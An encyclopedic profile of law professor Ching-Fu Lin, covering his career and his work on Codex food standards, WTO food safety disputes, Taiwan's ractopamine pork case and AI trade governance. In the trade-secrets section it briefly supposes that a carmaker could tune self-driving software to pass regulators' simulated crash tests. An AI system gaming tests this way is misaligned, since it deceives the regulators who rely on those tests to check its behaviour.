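# Ching-Fu Lin: career and work on trade law, food safety and AI governance

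## Education, posts and collaborators

Ching-Fu Lin (林勤富) is Professor of Law at National Tsing Hua University in Hsinchu, Taiwan, and director of its Institute of Law for Science and Technology. He studies international economic law, the treaties and institutions that govern trade and investment between states, and focuses on where those treaties involve questions of science and technology. He became known for articles on international food safety law. From about 2018 he also wrote on artificial intelligence, often with Han-Wei Liu, arguing that trade law should leave countries room to regulate AI differently and that transparency has limits as a way to make algorithmic decisions accountable.

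### Training

Lin earned degrees in law and chemical engineering from National Taiwan University in 2007. Lin's CV from the mid-2010s lists internships at the industrial gas company Air Liquide in Paris in 2005 and at a Beijing law firm in 2006. Lin came to trade law through moot courts, competitions in which law students argue an invented case. In 2007 Lin's team won the prizes for written submissions in the Asian round of a moot on the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main trade agreements and hears disputes between its members.

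Lin also began working on health law in 2006–07, as a research assistant on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. In 2007 the Ministry of Education awarded him a scholarship to study international health law abroad. His first article, in 2008, was about a compulsory licence Taiwan had issued for Philips's patents on recordable discs. Such a licence lets a firm use a patent without the owner's consent.

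He continued to work on the scholarship's subject at Harvard Law School, where he earned the LL.M., a one-year master's degree, in 2010 and the S.J.D., a research doctorate, in 2015. Between 2011 and 2014 he published four law review articles on how states and international bodies regulate food safety. He also assisted William Alford, a scholar of Chinese law, with a course on law in China.

In 2013–14 Lin held a student fellowship at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, which works on health law, biotechnology and bioethics. The fellowship is named after Peter Barton Hutt, a leading American food and drug lawyer. Lin's research paper for that year, listed on the Petrie-Flom Center's page *Ching-Fu Lin*, is about how public and private food safety regulation interact. He had presented a paper with almost the same title in June 2013 at the Global Administrative Law Seminar in Viterbo, Italy, where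 it won the best paper award. He also wrote twelve posts for the center's blog, many of them on the American Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011. In one, he asked whether that law might raise trade concerns at the WTO, and much of his later writing also deals with the link between domestic food rules and trade obligations.

Lin won two Harvard prizes near the end of the doctorate: the Yong K. Kim Memorial Prize (2014), for the year's best paper in East Asian legal studies, and the John Gallup Laylin Memorial Prize (2015), for the best paper in public international law. Lin spent the last academic year of the doctorate, from September 2014 to May 2015, as a visiting fellow at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, where the WTO and the World Health Organization are based.

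### Tsing Hua and the turn to AI

Lin joined National Tsing Hua University as an assistant professor in August 2015. The university promoted him to associate professor in August 2018 and to full professor in August 2022, and he became director of the institute in February 2025. The August 2026 version of his faculty profile, *林勤富*, still lists him as director and also as head of a part-time master's programme in health policy and management.

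National Tsing Hua University gave Lin its Junior Research Award in 2017. In the citation, *國立清華大學第 20 屆新進人員研究獎得獎人簡介*, the university praised his combination of legal and scientific training, credited him with more than twenty publications, and listed his fields as international health law, food safety and risk regulation, and trade law. The citation does not mention AI, which became prominent in his work the following year. In 2018, Lin and Liu published a first survey, in Chinese, of the legal issues of AI. Lin spent that autumn at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where he spoke on China's social credit system. The same year, Taiwan's Ministry of Science and Technology gave him a Young Scholar Fellowship, a five-year grant (2018–2023) for research on AI law and governance.

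After Lin took up AI, he continued to work on food law. He published on it in 2019, 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and in February 2022 he gave Taiwan's Constitutional Court an expert opinion on international trade, food safety and the division of powers between central and local government.

Lin then received two national honours. The Ta-You Wu Memorial Award (2021), from the same ministry, goes to at most 45 younger associate professors and researchers of equal rank with excellent results each year, according to 鄭 (2024), *成大青年學者李崇綱、莊雅棠 榮獲國科會113年度吳大猷先生紀念獎*, a newspaper report on a later round. The Outstanding Research Award (2024) comes from the ministry's successor, the National Science and Technology Council. The council's list of that year's winners, *113 年度國科會傑出研究獎獲獎人名單*, includes mathematicians, chemical engineers, historians and political scientists, so a law professor competes with researchers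 from many other fields.

Lin has held visiting and honorary posts outside Taiwan. Online biographical notes tend to list several of them as current long after they ended. The dates below come from the month-by-month list in the Asian Center for WTO & International Health Law and Policy's *Ching-Fu Lin (林勤富)*, except for the later end dates, which come from National Tsing Hua University's records.

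| Institution | Role | Dates | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkman Klein Center, Harvard | Visiting scholar | Sept–Dec 2018 | Over |
| Academy of Food Law and Policy, United States | Trustee | Apr 2019–Sept 2022 | Over |
| Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation, UNSW Sydney | Visiting scholar | Nov 2019–Jan 2020 | Over |
| Brocher Foundation, Geneva | Visiting scholar | 2023 | Over |
| American Society of International Law, technology group | Vice chair, then co-chair | Apr 2023–2026 | Almost certainly over |
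| Melbourne Law School | Senior fellow | July 2024–2026 | In its last months or over |
| Centre for Digital Law, Singapore Management University | Senior research affiliate | Jan 2025–2027 | Held |

Lin became co-chair of the American Society of International Law's International Law and Technology Interest Group in April 2024. Liu, who had moved up from vice chair a year earlier, served as co-chair for two years. A term of the same length would have ended for Lin at the society's meeting in April 2026. This is consistent with a new vice chair taking office at that meeting, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Professor Julien Chaisse elected Vice Chair of ASIL*.

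The Melbourne and Singapore posts are honorary. Lin taught a course on AI law and policy in Asia at Melbourne, according to Melbourne Law School's *Professor Ching-Fu Lin*. In Singapore, the SMU Centre for Digital Law describes its affiliates in *Affiliates* as mostly researchers from partner institutions who join its events, projects or publications.

### Collaborators

Han-Wei Liu co-wrote 12 of the 25 journal pieces that Tsing Hua lists for Lin from 2018 to 2025, a high share in a discipline where many people write alone. Liu practised at two law firms in Taipei before taking a doctorate in Geneva, and started at Tsing Hua in August 2015, the same month as Lin. The two kept collaborating after Liu left for Monash University in Melbourne in 2018 and moved to Singapore Management University in 2023. Liu is now an associate professor there and deputy director of the centre where Lin is an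 affiliate.

Lin and Liu began with regulatory coherence, the treaty clauses on how governments make rules, for example by consultation and impact assessment. With Yu-Jie Chen they wrote on China's social credit system and on an American court's use of a risk-scoring program. With Chang-hsien Tsai they wrote on regulatory sandboxes, schemes that let firms try out new products under relaxed rules. Their best-known joint piece is probably the 2020 article on AI and trade in the *Harvard International Law Journal*. Their latest work is on chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain, stages that a few firms or states control and can therefore use to exert pressure. Liu's 2026 CV lists another joint article on that subject for the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, and a grant on export controls that the two share with colleagues in Australia and Qatar. An outsider cannot tell who contributed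 which idea to these papers, so all the coauthors share credit for the arguments.

Shin-yi Peng, the senior colleague, has taught at the Tsing Hua institute since 2000, directed it from 2007 to 2012 and is now dean of the College of Technology Management, according to National Tsing Hua University. Peng was a member of the National Communications Commission, Taiwan's telecommunications and broadcasting regulator, from 2012 to 2016, and has been on the WTO's list of suggested panellists for trade disputes since 2011. Peng, Liu and Lin edited *Governing Science and Technology under the International Economic Order* (2018), on the large regional trade agreements of the 2010s. Peng, Lin and Thomas Streinz of New York University then edited *Artificial Intelligence and International Economic Law* (2021).

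Lin has written with Chien-Huei Wu, a research professor at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, on Taiwan's response to COVID-19, its exclusion from the World Health Organization and its status in international law. Wu previously worked as a district attorney and received a doctorate from the European University Institute in Florence in 2009. According to Europa-Kolleg Hamburg, Wu's books include one on the WTO and "Greater China" and one on export restrictions.

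### Taiwan's status and Inter-Asian law

Taiwan's international status is of obvious interest to a trade lawyer in Hsinchu, since Taiwan belongs to the WTO, as a "separate customs territory", but not to the United Nations. In a 2022 essay for the German legal blog *Verfassungsblog*, Wu and Lin traced the creation of a state in Taiwan to its democratisation. In a 2023 essay for the same blog, they disputed what they called a myth about Resolution 2758, the 1971 vote that gave China's UN seat to the government in Beijing. They published a longer article with two other co-authors in 2024.

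Wu, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Economic Cooperation in the Shadow of Contested Sovereignty*, took up the broader question of how two governments trade when each disputes the other's claim to rule. They compared China and Taiwan, the two Koreas, and the two parts of Cyprus. They found that China's own laws treat trade with Taiwan as an internal matter, although its WTO commitments oblige it to deal with Taiwan as a separate entity. Trade across the line in Cyprus was close to nil for decades, until the Republic of Cyprus joined the European Union in 2004 and the EU took over the rules for it. That steadied the trade but also hardened the division. They concluded that political sensitivity sets the limits of economic cooperation. Bogdanova (2025), who reviewed the book for *World Trade Review*, found the Chinese and Korean cases convincing evidence that political confrontation can outweigh both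 the gains from trade and a shared language and culture. The evidence on China and Taiwan is more mixed. By the book's own account, Taiwan depends on exports to China and China on Taiwanese chips, so hostility has limited what the two governments agree on far more than what their companies sell.

*Inter-Asian Law*, which Lin edited with the comparative lawyer and anthropologist Matthew Erie, grew out of a workshop at Tsing Hua in December 2022. Cambridge University Press published it online, free to read, on 16 December 2025, though Tsing Hua's profile of Lin still calls it forthcoming. The book collects fifteen chapters on law that moves between Asian jurisdictions, for instance through judges who cite neighbouring courts or lawyers who carry contract practice across borders. Comparative lawyers have tended to assume instead that modern law travels from West to East and from North to South.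 The editors' introduction, *The Emergence of Inter-Asian Law*, defines the term as a framework for studying interactions between Asian jurisdictions that bring about legal, regulatory or normative change, which is broad enough to cover almost any contact between two Asian legal systems. They call the field nascent and concede that parties choosing a law for their dealings still often favour English, American or Western European law.

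### The trade law behind the work

The WTO opened in 1995 and has more than 160 members. Each accepts a common set of agreements and can bring another member before a panel of trade experts for breaking them. Two of these agreements matter most for Lin's work because both limit what governments may demand of products.

The SPS ("sanitary and phytosanitary") Agreement covers measures against risks such as contaminated food, pests and animal disease. Each member can choose how much protection it wants, but its measures must have a scientific basis and normally a risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, a government may act provisionally while it seeks more.

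The TBT Agreement ("technical barriers to trade") covers most other product rules, from labelling to machine safety. Under its central test, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim such as safety or environmental protection.

Both agreements also promote harmonisation, or aligning different countries' rules with a common standard, by requiring members to base their rules on international standards where these exist. For food, the SPS Agreement refers to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. A government that wants stricter protection than a Codex standard provides has to justify it scientifically.

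A government that loses before a panel may appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats. The United States blocked new appointments from 2017, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. After that, a losing government could keep the panel's ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that the Appellate Body could not hear.

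## Science and politics in food safety and health law

Lin's early articles are about the lack of coordination in global food safety regulation. *Assessing the Relative Influence and Efficacy of Public and Private Food Safety* (Halabi and Lin, 2017) gives the example of a can of tuna eaten in Michigan, which may hold fish caught off Australia, processed in Thailand and canned in Spain. Each government makes rules for its own territory, the WTO limits how far those rules may restrict trade, Codex writes international standards, and supermarket chains set conditions for their suppliers. No treaty or institution coordinates all of these rules. The World Health Organization (WHO) had the legal powers to try, but in more than sixty years it had not adopted any international agreement on food safety. Lin proposed a framework treaty, which Halabi and Lin compare to the WHO's convention on tobacco.

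### Codex and the ractopamine vote

Lin (2013), in *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science*, explains how Codex turned from a technical body into a place where governments fight over trade. Before 1995 its standards were voluntary. A government that disliked a draft could let it pass and then ignore it, so members usually adopted standards by consensus, even though the rules allowed a majority vote. The SPS Agreement made these standards matter more. The governments negotiating it feared that countries would protect their farmers with sham health rules and wanted an objective way to spot such rules. They chose science as the test and Codex as the reference point for food. Lin calls this the "scientification of politics".

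It also gave governments a reason to fight over Codex's decisions. A meat-exporting country gains from a permissive standard because importing countries then have to justify anything stricter. Members began to judge drafts by their effect on trade, which is the "politicization of science" in Lin's title. The WTO offers no check on this. Lin interprets a 2002 ruling on sardine labelling to mean that the Appellate Body did not consider it the WTO's job to review how Codex had arrived at a standard.

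Lin's main example is ractopamine, a feed additive that makes cattle and pigs put on lean muscle instead of fat. Farmers give it in the last stage before slaughter, so there is no waiting period for the animal's body to clear it. When Lin wrote, about 25 countries allowed the drug and some 160 banned or restricted it.

Codex gets its scientific advice on such drugs from a committee of outside experts run jointly by the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In 1993 the committee found the evidence on ractopamine inadequate. In 2004 it set an acceptable daily intake and proposed maximum residue limits for meat. It drew on a study of the drug's effects on the human heart, sponsored by Eli Lilly, the manufacturer's parent company. The committee confirmed its conclusions in 2006, and again in 2010 after looking at new data from China.

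Codex members still put off a decision every year from 2008 to 2011. The United States, Canada, Brazil, Australia and other supporters said the deadlock was undermining the expert committee. China, the European Union, India, Russia and others replied that safety questions remained open, and China pointed out that it and the EU produced about 70% of the world's pork. In 2011 members voted 68 to 59 against holding a vote. In July 2012 they adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions.

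The experts had stood by their conclusions since 2004 without persuading the opponents, and a vote eventually settled the matter. The vote would have been tied if one government had switched sides, yet the SPS Agreement gives the resulting standard the same status as one that every member supports. Codex had also adopted a standard on growth hormones by a close vote in 1995, 33 to 29.

Lin thinks neither expertise nor voting can justify a standard alone, because the science can be uncertain but sound science still has something to contribute. He turns to procedure instead, proposing that experts declare their interests in writing every year and orally before each meeting, and that Codex check these declarations. He also wants Codex to publish minutes, minority opinions and its exchanges with governments. But he warns that very strict rules on interests could deprive Codex of good advice,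 because in some specialised fields few qualified scientists have never worked with industry. He also warns that publishing too many formal documents can make it harder for the public to find what it needs to know.

These reforms only partly address the problems Lin identifies. Governments, not the expert committee, split over ractopamine, and rules about experts' interests would not stop the committee from relying on studies that companies pay for. Lin says governments fight over Codex standards because a standard can decide a trade dispute, and better minutes would not remove that incentive. His evidence about governments' motives is also circumstantial, because he mostly matches their positions to the interests of their meat industries.

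### Supermarkets as regulators

Private companies also make food rules. Lin (2013), in *Public-Private Regime Interactions in Global Food Safety Governance*, argued that these companies had gradually taken over work that states did badly, and that lawyers should ask how the public and private systems can work together instead of drawing boundaries between them.

His main example of private rule-making is GlobalGAP, a certification scheme for farms that European retailers started in 1997. Twenty years later it certified more than 134,000 farms in at least 116 countries. Businesses demand the certificate from other businesses, so shoppers see no label. European companies make up 93% of the retail members. In 2005 St Vincent and the Grenadines complained at the WTO that the scheme's rules were stricter than international standards and government requirements. But the SPS Agreement binds governments,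 not supermarkets. Halabi and Lin see a clearer breach where a state writes GlobalGAP's rules into law, since the state then has to justify them scientifically.

Halabi and Lin compared the GlobalGAP and Codex standards on farmed fish, fresh produce, the bodies that certify farms, and traceability (the ability to follow a product back to its source). They then looked at Thailand, Honduras and the United States, where both sets of standards apply. In practice, they judged influence largely by how many farms met each standard, and efficacy by whether GlobalGAP's extra demands seemed to make food safer.

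GlobalGAP was much more detailed and required far more paperwork. In Thailand, whose national programme follows Codex, nearly half of 363,946 registered farms had national certification by May 2008. Only 923 qualified for GlobalGAP that year, and the number later fell to 277. Researchers at Kasetsart University in Bangkok had audited 18 Thai shrimp farms against GlobalGAP's criteria. The farms met about half of the aquaculture criteria and about a quarter of the general criteria for all farms. They failed the aquaculture criteria mostly on procedures for customer complaints and product recalls, not on practices that keep shrimp safe.

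The situation in Honduras was similar. Walmart's distributor for Central America bought from about 284 growers, of whom 30 had passed GlobalGAP certification. Most of the others already followed the safety practices that Codex recommends, such as pest control and general cleanliness, but fell short in areas such as postharvest facilities. Walmart wrote a looser version of the standard for them. For washing hands in the fields, it accepted a bucket with a spigot and disinfectant soap instead of the running water that GlobalGAP required.

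Halabi and Lin concluded that private certification would keep spreading, that its costs exclude small and poor producers, and that public standards remain indispensable because retailers are not elected. Their evidence on safety is thin. It comes from two small studies, one of eighteen shrimp farms and the other of a single company's suppliers, and neither counted illnesses or contaminated shipments. The findings give good reason to doubt that the paperwork is worth its cost, but they don't prove that it isn't.

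### Korea's ban on Fukushima fish

In 2013, Korea banned 28 fishery products from eight Japanese prefectures after news that contaminated water had leaked into the sea from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant. Japan challenged the ban at the WTO in 2015.

Lawyers usually divide the SPS Agreement's main duties into two groups. The science-based duties require evidence and risk assessment. The others, which come from older trade law, forbid governments to discriminate arbitrarily between countries where similar conditions prevail or to restrict trade more than their chosen level of protection requires. Every earlier complainant under the agreement had relied on at least one science-based duty, but Japan relied on none in its main case against Korea's ban. It argued that Korea treated Japanese fish worse than fish with similar contamination, and that Korea could protect its consumers just as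 well by testing for radioactive caesium and rejecting anything above 100 becquerels per kilogram.

The panel agreed with Japan on both points in 2018. It found that food from Japan and from elsewhere had a similar potential to contain caesium below that limit, and that testing would keep consumers' exposure under 1 millisievert a year, a ceiling Korea had taken from Codex.

The Appellate Body reversed both findings in April 2019. It held that the panel had focused too narrowly on measurements in food when it assessed discrimination. Conditions in a country's territory, such as a recent nuclear release, can also affect the likelihood of contamination, and the expert evidence suggested that caesium levels were probably higher in Japanese food, though very low everywhere. Korea had defined its level of protection in three parts: radioactivity no higher than in the ordinary environment, as low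 as reasonably achievable, and below 1 millisievert a year. The panel had tested Japan's alternative mainly against the 1 millisievert limit and had not explained how it accounted for the other two parts.

The Appellate Body reversed the panel but did not decide whether the ban was discriminatory or excessive. It upheld only a finding that Korea had published too little information about its measures.

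Lin and Yoshiko Naiki, a specialist in trade law, wrote about the case in "An SPS Dispute without Science?" (2022). They argue that the two groups of duties cannot be kept apart, because comparing the risk of contamination in two countries requires science, as does working out whether a caesium test would achieve a given dose limit. They think Japan's attempt to bypass the science backfired, since its case still depended on scientific questions. They advise future complainants to include science-based claims. They also criticise the panel for inferring Korea's level of protection from the measures Korea applied, and the Appellate Body for an opaque ruling that left the dispute unsettled.

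The case record supports Lin and Naiki's main point, since the panel consulted scientific experts on both of Japan's claims. Their explanation of why the Appellate Body stopped is more speculative, and the Appellate Body did not give it as a reason. They "surmise" that it did not want a government to win a food safety case without being judged against the science-based duties, because those duties would then become superfluous. Brewster and Fischer (2021), in *Fishy SPS Measures?*, had already offered a simpler explanation. They argued that the Appellate Body has no power to find facts and so cannot correct a panel's mistakes, which can let the defending government win. Lin and Naiki doubt that missing facts were the obstacle, because the panel had made extensive findings and the Appellate Body did not discuss whether they were sufficient.

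Their advice to complainants is also open to question. In *Fukushima Revisited*, Ishikawa examined China's ban on Japanese seafood, imposed in August 2023 on the day Japan began releasing treated water from the plant. Radiation is generally thought to carry some cancer risk at any dose, and under WTO case law a food risk assessment need only show that harm is possible, so a government can almost always produce one that supports a ban. Ishikawa thought Japan might well win a first case, because China would struggle to show that it had based the ban on a risk assessment. China could then carry out an assessment and keep the ban. Science-based claims might also have won Japan a ruling in the Korean dispute without opening the market.

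Lin and Naiki returned to the subject in 2024 with "Reasserting the Role of Science", a seven-page article for *ASIL Insights* on food safety and radionuclides after Fukushima. By then most governments had dropped their restrictions without litigation. Of the 55 countries and regions that restricted Japanese food after the accident, 41 had stopped by October 2021. The EU followed in August 2023 and Taiwan in November 2025, according to the Japanese agriculture ministry's page *Food Safety and Radionuclides after March 2011*.

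### The pork case in Taiwan

The ractopamine limits that Codex adopted in 2012 later became the subject of a constitutional case in Taiwan. In August 2020 the government decided to admit American pork containing the drug (吳, 2023, *地方議會依地方制度法及釋字第527號而聲請釋憲？*). Several cities had passed ordinances, some of them years earlier, that banned any trace of it in pork on sale. The central government declared these void or refused to approve them, and five city councils, including Taipei's, went to the Constitutional Court. Li Hui-tsung, a law professor who advised the Court, compared the national limits with those of Codex. Both allow 10 parts per billion in muscle and 40 in liver, but for kidney Taiwan allows 40 and Codex 90.

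According to Lin's written opinion, the Court asked for his expert view on two questions. The first was whether the power to set residue limits belongs to central government, local government or both. The second was whether a local ban on pork that the central government has allowed into the country intrudes on the central government's constitutional power over trade policy, or creates a trade barrier that breaks international law.

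Lin testified about the pork limits at a hearing on 22 February 2022 and placed them in an international context. In his slides, he described food safety as a matter of hygiene, risk assessment, fair trading, labelling and open decision-making, which calls for international rules because countries depend so heavily on imported food. He explained that the SPS Agreement applies to any health measure that affects trade, even indirectly, including laws, decrees and regulations of every kind. These measures must satisfy its rules on harmonisation, science, necessity and non-discrimination. On that reading, a city's ban on imported pork can raise a WTO problem for Taiwan just as a national ban can.

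Another expert, Chiu Wen-tsong of Academia Sinica, explained to the Court that setting a residue limit involves a political choice. Regulators take the highest dose at which experiments show no harmful effect and divide it by a safety factor to get the acceptable daily intake. They then set the limit so that the residue a person eats in meat each day stays below that intake. The safety factor can range from 10 to 1,000, and opinions differ on the right figure. Setting the limit therefore means deciding how much risk people should run, and Chiu argued that the constitution does not reserve this decision for central government. The choice of safety factor also helps explain the deadlock at Codex, where governments could accept the same experiments and still want different limits.

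On 13 May 2022 the Constitutional Court (憲法法庭) held in *111年憲判字第6號* (2022) that residue limits for ractopamine and similar drugs in imported meat are a matter for central legislation, and that the central government had acted constitutionally in striking down the ordinances. The majority relied mainly on the constitution's provisions on public health and on the free movement of goods inside the country. Justice Huang (黃), in *憲法法庭111年憲判字第6號判決部分協同部分不同意見書* (2022), reached the same result for imported pork based on the central government's power over foreign trade and the WTO agreements, the reasoning closest to Lin's subject. Justice Tsai (蔡), in *憲法法庭111年憲判字第6號判決不同意見書* (2022), dissented, noting that the constitution also lists health among local powers. Chang Chih-wei, a legal scholar, later criticised the Court for accepting different safety standards for domestic and imported meat without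 explaining how it had weighed the competing interests.

### Pandemics and blockchain

Two of Lin's 2020 articles apply similar questions about international institutions to COVID-19. "Breaking State-Centric Shackles in the WHO", written with Chien-Huei Wu and Han-Wei Liu, presents Taiwan, which the WHO excludes, as a possible catalyst for reforming an organisation whose membership is built around recognised states. In the other, Lin asks whether the pandemic called for a new way of settling disputes under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how states report and respond to outbreaks. Governments that disagree under those rules can negotiate or turn to the WHO's director-general, but they can go to arbitration only if both have accepted it. At the WTO, a government can bring a complaint without the other side's consent.

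In another 2020 article, "Blockchainizing Food Law?", Lin turned to technology, weighing the "promises and perils" of using blockchain to trace food and check its safety and sustainability. A blockchain is a shared record that no party can easily alter alone. That suits a supply chain in which farmers, shippers and shops have little reason to trust one another's records. But the technology protects an entry only after someone has made it, so a false statement about where a fish came from is just as hard to alter as a true one. Halabi and Lin had already cited research that pointed to the same weakness in ordinary tracing systems, where heavy documentation can cause confusion and delay if companies describe the same product in different ways or leave information out.

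The article reappeared as a chapter in *Food Safety and Technology Governance* (Ni and Lin, 2022), which also covers gene editing, cloned animal products and plant-based meat. In 2023 Lin and Chang-hsien Tsai extended the inquiry from food to human rights, examining how far blockchain could help hold multinational companies responsible for conditions at their suppliers.

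## Artificial intelligence in trade law: the case against uniform rules

Governments began to fight over Codex standards once the SPS Agreement gave those standards legal weight. Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement could do the same for AI standards, since it lets WTO members depart from an international standard only where it would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A voluntary standard could then become a trade obligation for countries that would not have chosen it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance*, Liu and Lin (2020) argued that trade law should not push countries towards common AI rules while governments are still working out how to regulate the technology.

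### Why rules will differ

Liu and Lin argue that an AI system reflects the values, preferences and population of the place it comes from, because people select and label the data it learns from. Governments also have different moral and legal traditions and different industries to look after. Liu and Lin therefore expect national rules on AI to diverge, and some of the differences to last even if regulators borrow from one another. They call this a new "global legal pluralism", in which several legal orders exist side by side and none fully overrides the others.

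Governments were already taking different approaches. The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing. A draft Chinese standard offered people an appeal after a decision was made, and only if it significantly affected them. A 2019 American bill would have required companies to check their own systems for bias and privacy risks.

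WTO law gives little guidance on such differences because its negotiators finished their work in the early years of the internet. Members have argued for two decades over whether music files and e-books sold online are goods or services, which fall under different agreements. Liu and Lin expected AI to make such questions harder.

Liu and Lin recommend that the WTO give governments a more flexible place to talk, for instance through a task force on AI and trade that could also learn from bodies such as the OECD. They want it to focus less on making rules specific and predictable and more on making them adaptable, to defer more to local values, and to be wary of harmonisation. The Appellate Body already expects an international standard to come from an open, transparent and impartial process, and Liu and Lin want tribunals to be strict before imposing any duty to cooperate on AI. Finally,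 they recommend that the WTO encourage experiments by small groups of governments and by private bodies, and learn from the ones that work.

They caution against treating their recommendations as fixed, because technology changes faster than law. They also warn that the countries with the best technology and the most data will probably dominate, which could open a new divide between North and South.

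The risk of a new divide is a problem for Liu and Lin's proposal. A poor country that imports all its AI has little bargaining power in an informal forum and might do better with a rule it can enforce. But binding rules don't guarantee compliance. Antigua won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling, and more than a decade later, as Liu and Lin note, it was losing hope that the United States would ever pay.

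### A car that spares the old

Liu and Lin's most developed example is a hypothetical Chinese law on self-driving cars. It would allow the sale of fully autonomous cars only if their makers program them to save the old rather than the young when a crash is unavoidable. The law would apply equally to Chinese and foreign cars, and China would defend it as a matter of public morals.

Trade agreements usually let governments restrict trade to protect public morals. In the gambling case, the WTO panel interpreted public morals as a community's or nation's standards of right and wrong, and gave members some scope to define these by their own values. China would still have to satisfy two provisions of the TBT Agreement.

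Article 2.1 forbids discrimination between "like" products. The Appellate Body decides likeness by asking how closely products compete in the market, considering factors such as their uses and consumers' preferences. A government's reasons for regulating matter only if they affect that competition. In an earlier dispute over a United States ban that covered clove but not menthol cigarettes, the Appellate Body treated the two as like products. Likeness here therefore depends on what Chinese car buyers want. If they would refuse a car that protects the young at the expense of the old, the two kinds of car may not be alike, in which case a complaint under Article 2.1 would fail. The cars are probably alike if buyers care mainly about price, range and comfort.

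Liu and Lin's analysis ends with likeness, but a complainant would also have to show that the law leaves imported cars worse off than Chinese ones. Even then, China could answer that the disadvantage comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The outcome could depend on whether Chinese manufacturers had already programmed their cars this way. If they had, a law that looks neutral would put nearly all the cost of redesign on foreign manufacturers.

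To apply the necessity test in Article 2.2 of the agreement, a tribunal weighs how much the law contributes to its aim, how much trade it restricts and what would happen if the aim were not met. It then compares the law with alternatives that China could reasonably use. An alternative does not count if it exists only in theory or would place an undue burden on China.

As an alternative, Liu and Lin consider having China make every company that sells self-driving cars pay for the harm the cars cause, through strict liability or compulsory insurance. They object that money can compensate for damaged property but not for a lost life. They also cite the legal scholar Bryan Casey, who argued that a profit-maximising company facing strict liability would program its cars to keep compensation low. Where courts base compensation on lost earnings, killing an old person usually costs less than killing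 a young one, so liability could push companies to spare the young over the old, the opposite of what China wants.

China could instead allow all the cars and label some of them "Certified Elderly-Pedestrian-Friendly". Liu and Lin ask who would decide which cars deserve the label, and how much it would help. The label probably would not help much, because it informs buyers, and the person most at risk is a pedestrian who did not choose the car.

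Liu and Lin don't say who would win. They think a tribunal would struggle to settle such moral questions without damaging trust in the WTO, and that governments and industry should discuss them before a dispute arises. On their analysis, though, China would have a fairly good case under Article 2.2, since neither alternative would make cars behave as it wants. Its case would be weaker on whether sparing the old really is a Chinese moral standard.

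### What the survey found

Liu and Lin support that point with a survey of how people think self-driving cars should behave. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people through an online game. In each round, players saw a car about to crash and chose which of two groups should survive. Liu and Lin report that people in China, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea preferred to save the old over the young, while people in much of the West preferred the opposite.

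That is a misreading. Worldwide, young characters had a 49-percentage-point higher chance of being spared than old ones. Awad and colleagues found this preference "much less pronounced" in a group of countries that includes Japan and Taiwan, but did not find it reversed. The mistake may come from their scores for groups of countries, which show how far each group is from the average, so a weak preference for the young looks like a preference for the old. Others have made the same mistake, including the 2019 psychology paper *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*.

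The survey is also weak evidence of what any nation believes. Its participants chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. Participants also had to pick one group or the other. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran studies with a revised design and concluded that this forced choice had produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally.

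The legal example still works as a hypothetical, because the gambling panel let governments define public morals for themselves and did not require a poll. But the survey supports Liu and Lin's wider argument less than they suggest. Awad and colleagues found strong preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They thought these preferences could be building blocks for a universal machine ethics, and that the differences between cultures, though substantial, did not rule out agreement.

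Germany's official guidelines are better evidence for pluralism. In 2017 an ethics commission there ruled out any distinction by age, sex or physical condition when a crash is unavoidable. A car that complied could not also satisfy a government that wanted children, or the old, spared first. The German rule also conflicts with survey respondents' strong preference for sparing the young, so governments may end up with different rules even where their publics broadly agree.

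More recent research complicates the claim that AI systems carry local values with them. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) used the survey's country data to test four older language models on choices a robot might face in care, teaching and services. In these data, people in China, Japan, Mexico and the United States all favour the young on balance, but to different degrees. The models matched both the direction and the relative strength of local preferences in only about 31% of test conditions in English and Spanish, and about 18% in Chinese and Japanese. GPT-4o did not distinguish between countries at all in about half of its conditions. The models' answers also changed with the setting. In Chinese, they mostly favoured the young in care scenarios and the old in service scenarios.

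These results give a government some reason to test imported systems against local expectations. They also suggest that a system's values may not be those of any country. Some may be accidents of training that no government would defend as its own morality.

### Trade secrets

In a 2021 chapter, "Public Morals, Trade Secrets, and the Dilemma of Regulating Automated Driving Systems", Lin examined the difficulty of regulating how automated cars handle moral choices. Governments have to be able to check these choices, but the software that makes them is valuable to its owner, and WTO members have to protect trade secrets under the organisation's agreement on intellectual property.

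Monash University's *Grapple with artificial intelligence now, or risk being stranded later*, a short 2021 piece based on the Harvard article, describes a hypothetical dispute of this kind, in which a developing country discovers a hidden age bias in imported self-driving cars and wants to ban them until the manufacturers remove it. In practice, an importing country might never find the bias, because secrecy can create what the piece calls a "legal black box", in addition to the technical difficulty of understanding how an algorithm reaches its decisions.

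Some newer trade agreements protect software more strongly. The CPTPP, an agreement among Pacific countries, generally bars governments from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of import. A regulator could instead test a car in simulated crashes without reading its code. But these tests cover only the situations the regulator thinks of, and a carmaker could tune its software to pass them.

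### Robot lawyers and the AI of 2019

Liu and Lin dated the article May 2019, before general-purpose chatbots came into wide use, and most of the AI systems they discuss do a single job. The robot lawyer they discuss is ROSS, a program that searched American case law and cost $69 a month. Its founders called it an AI lawyer, but Liu and Lin thought it was closer to a smarter legal database.

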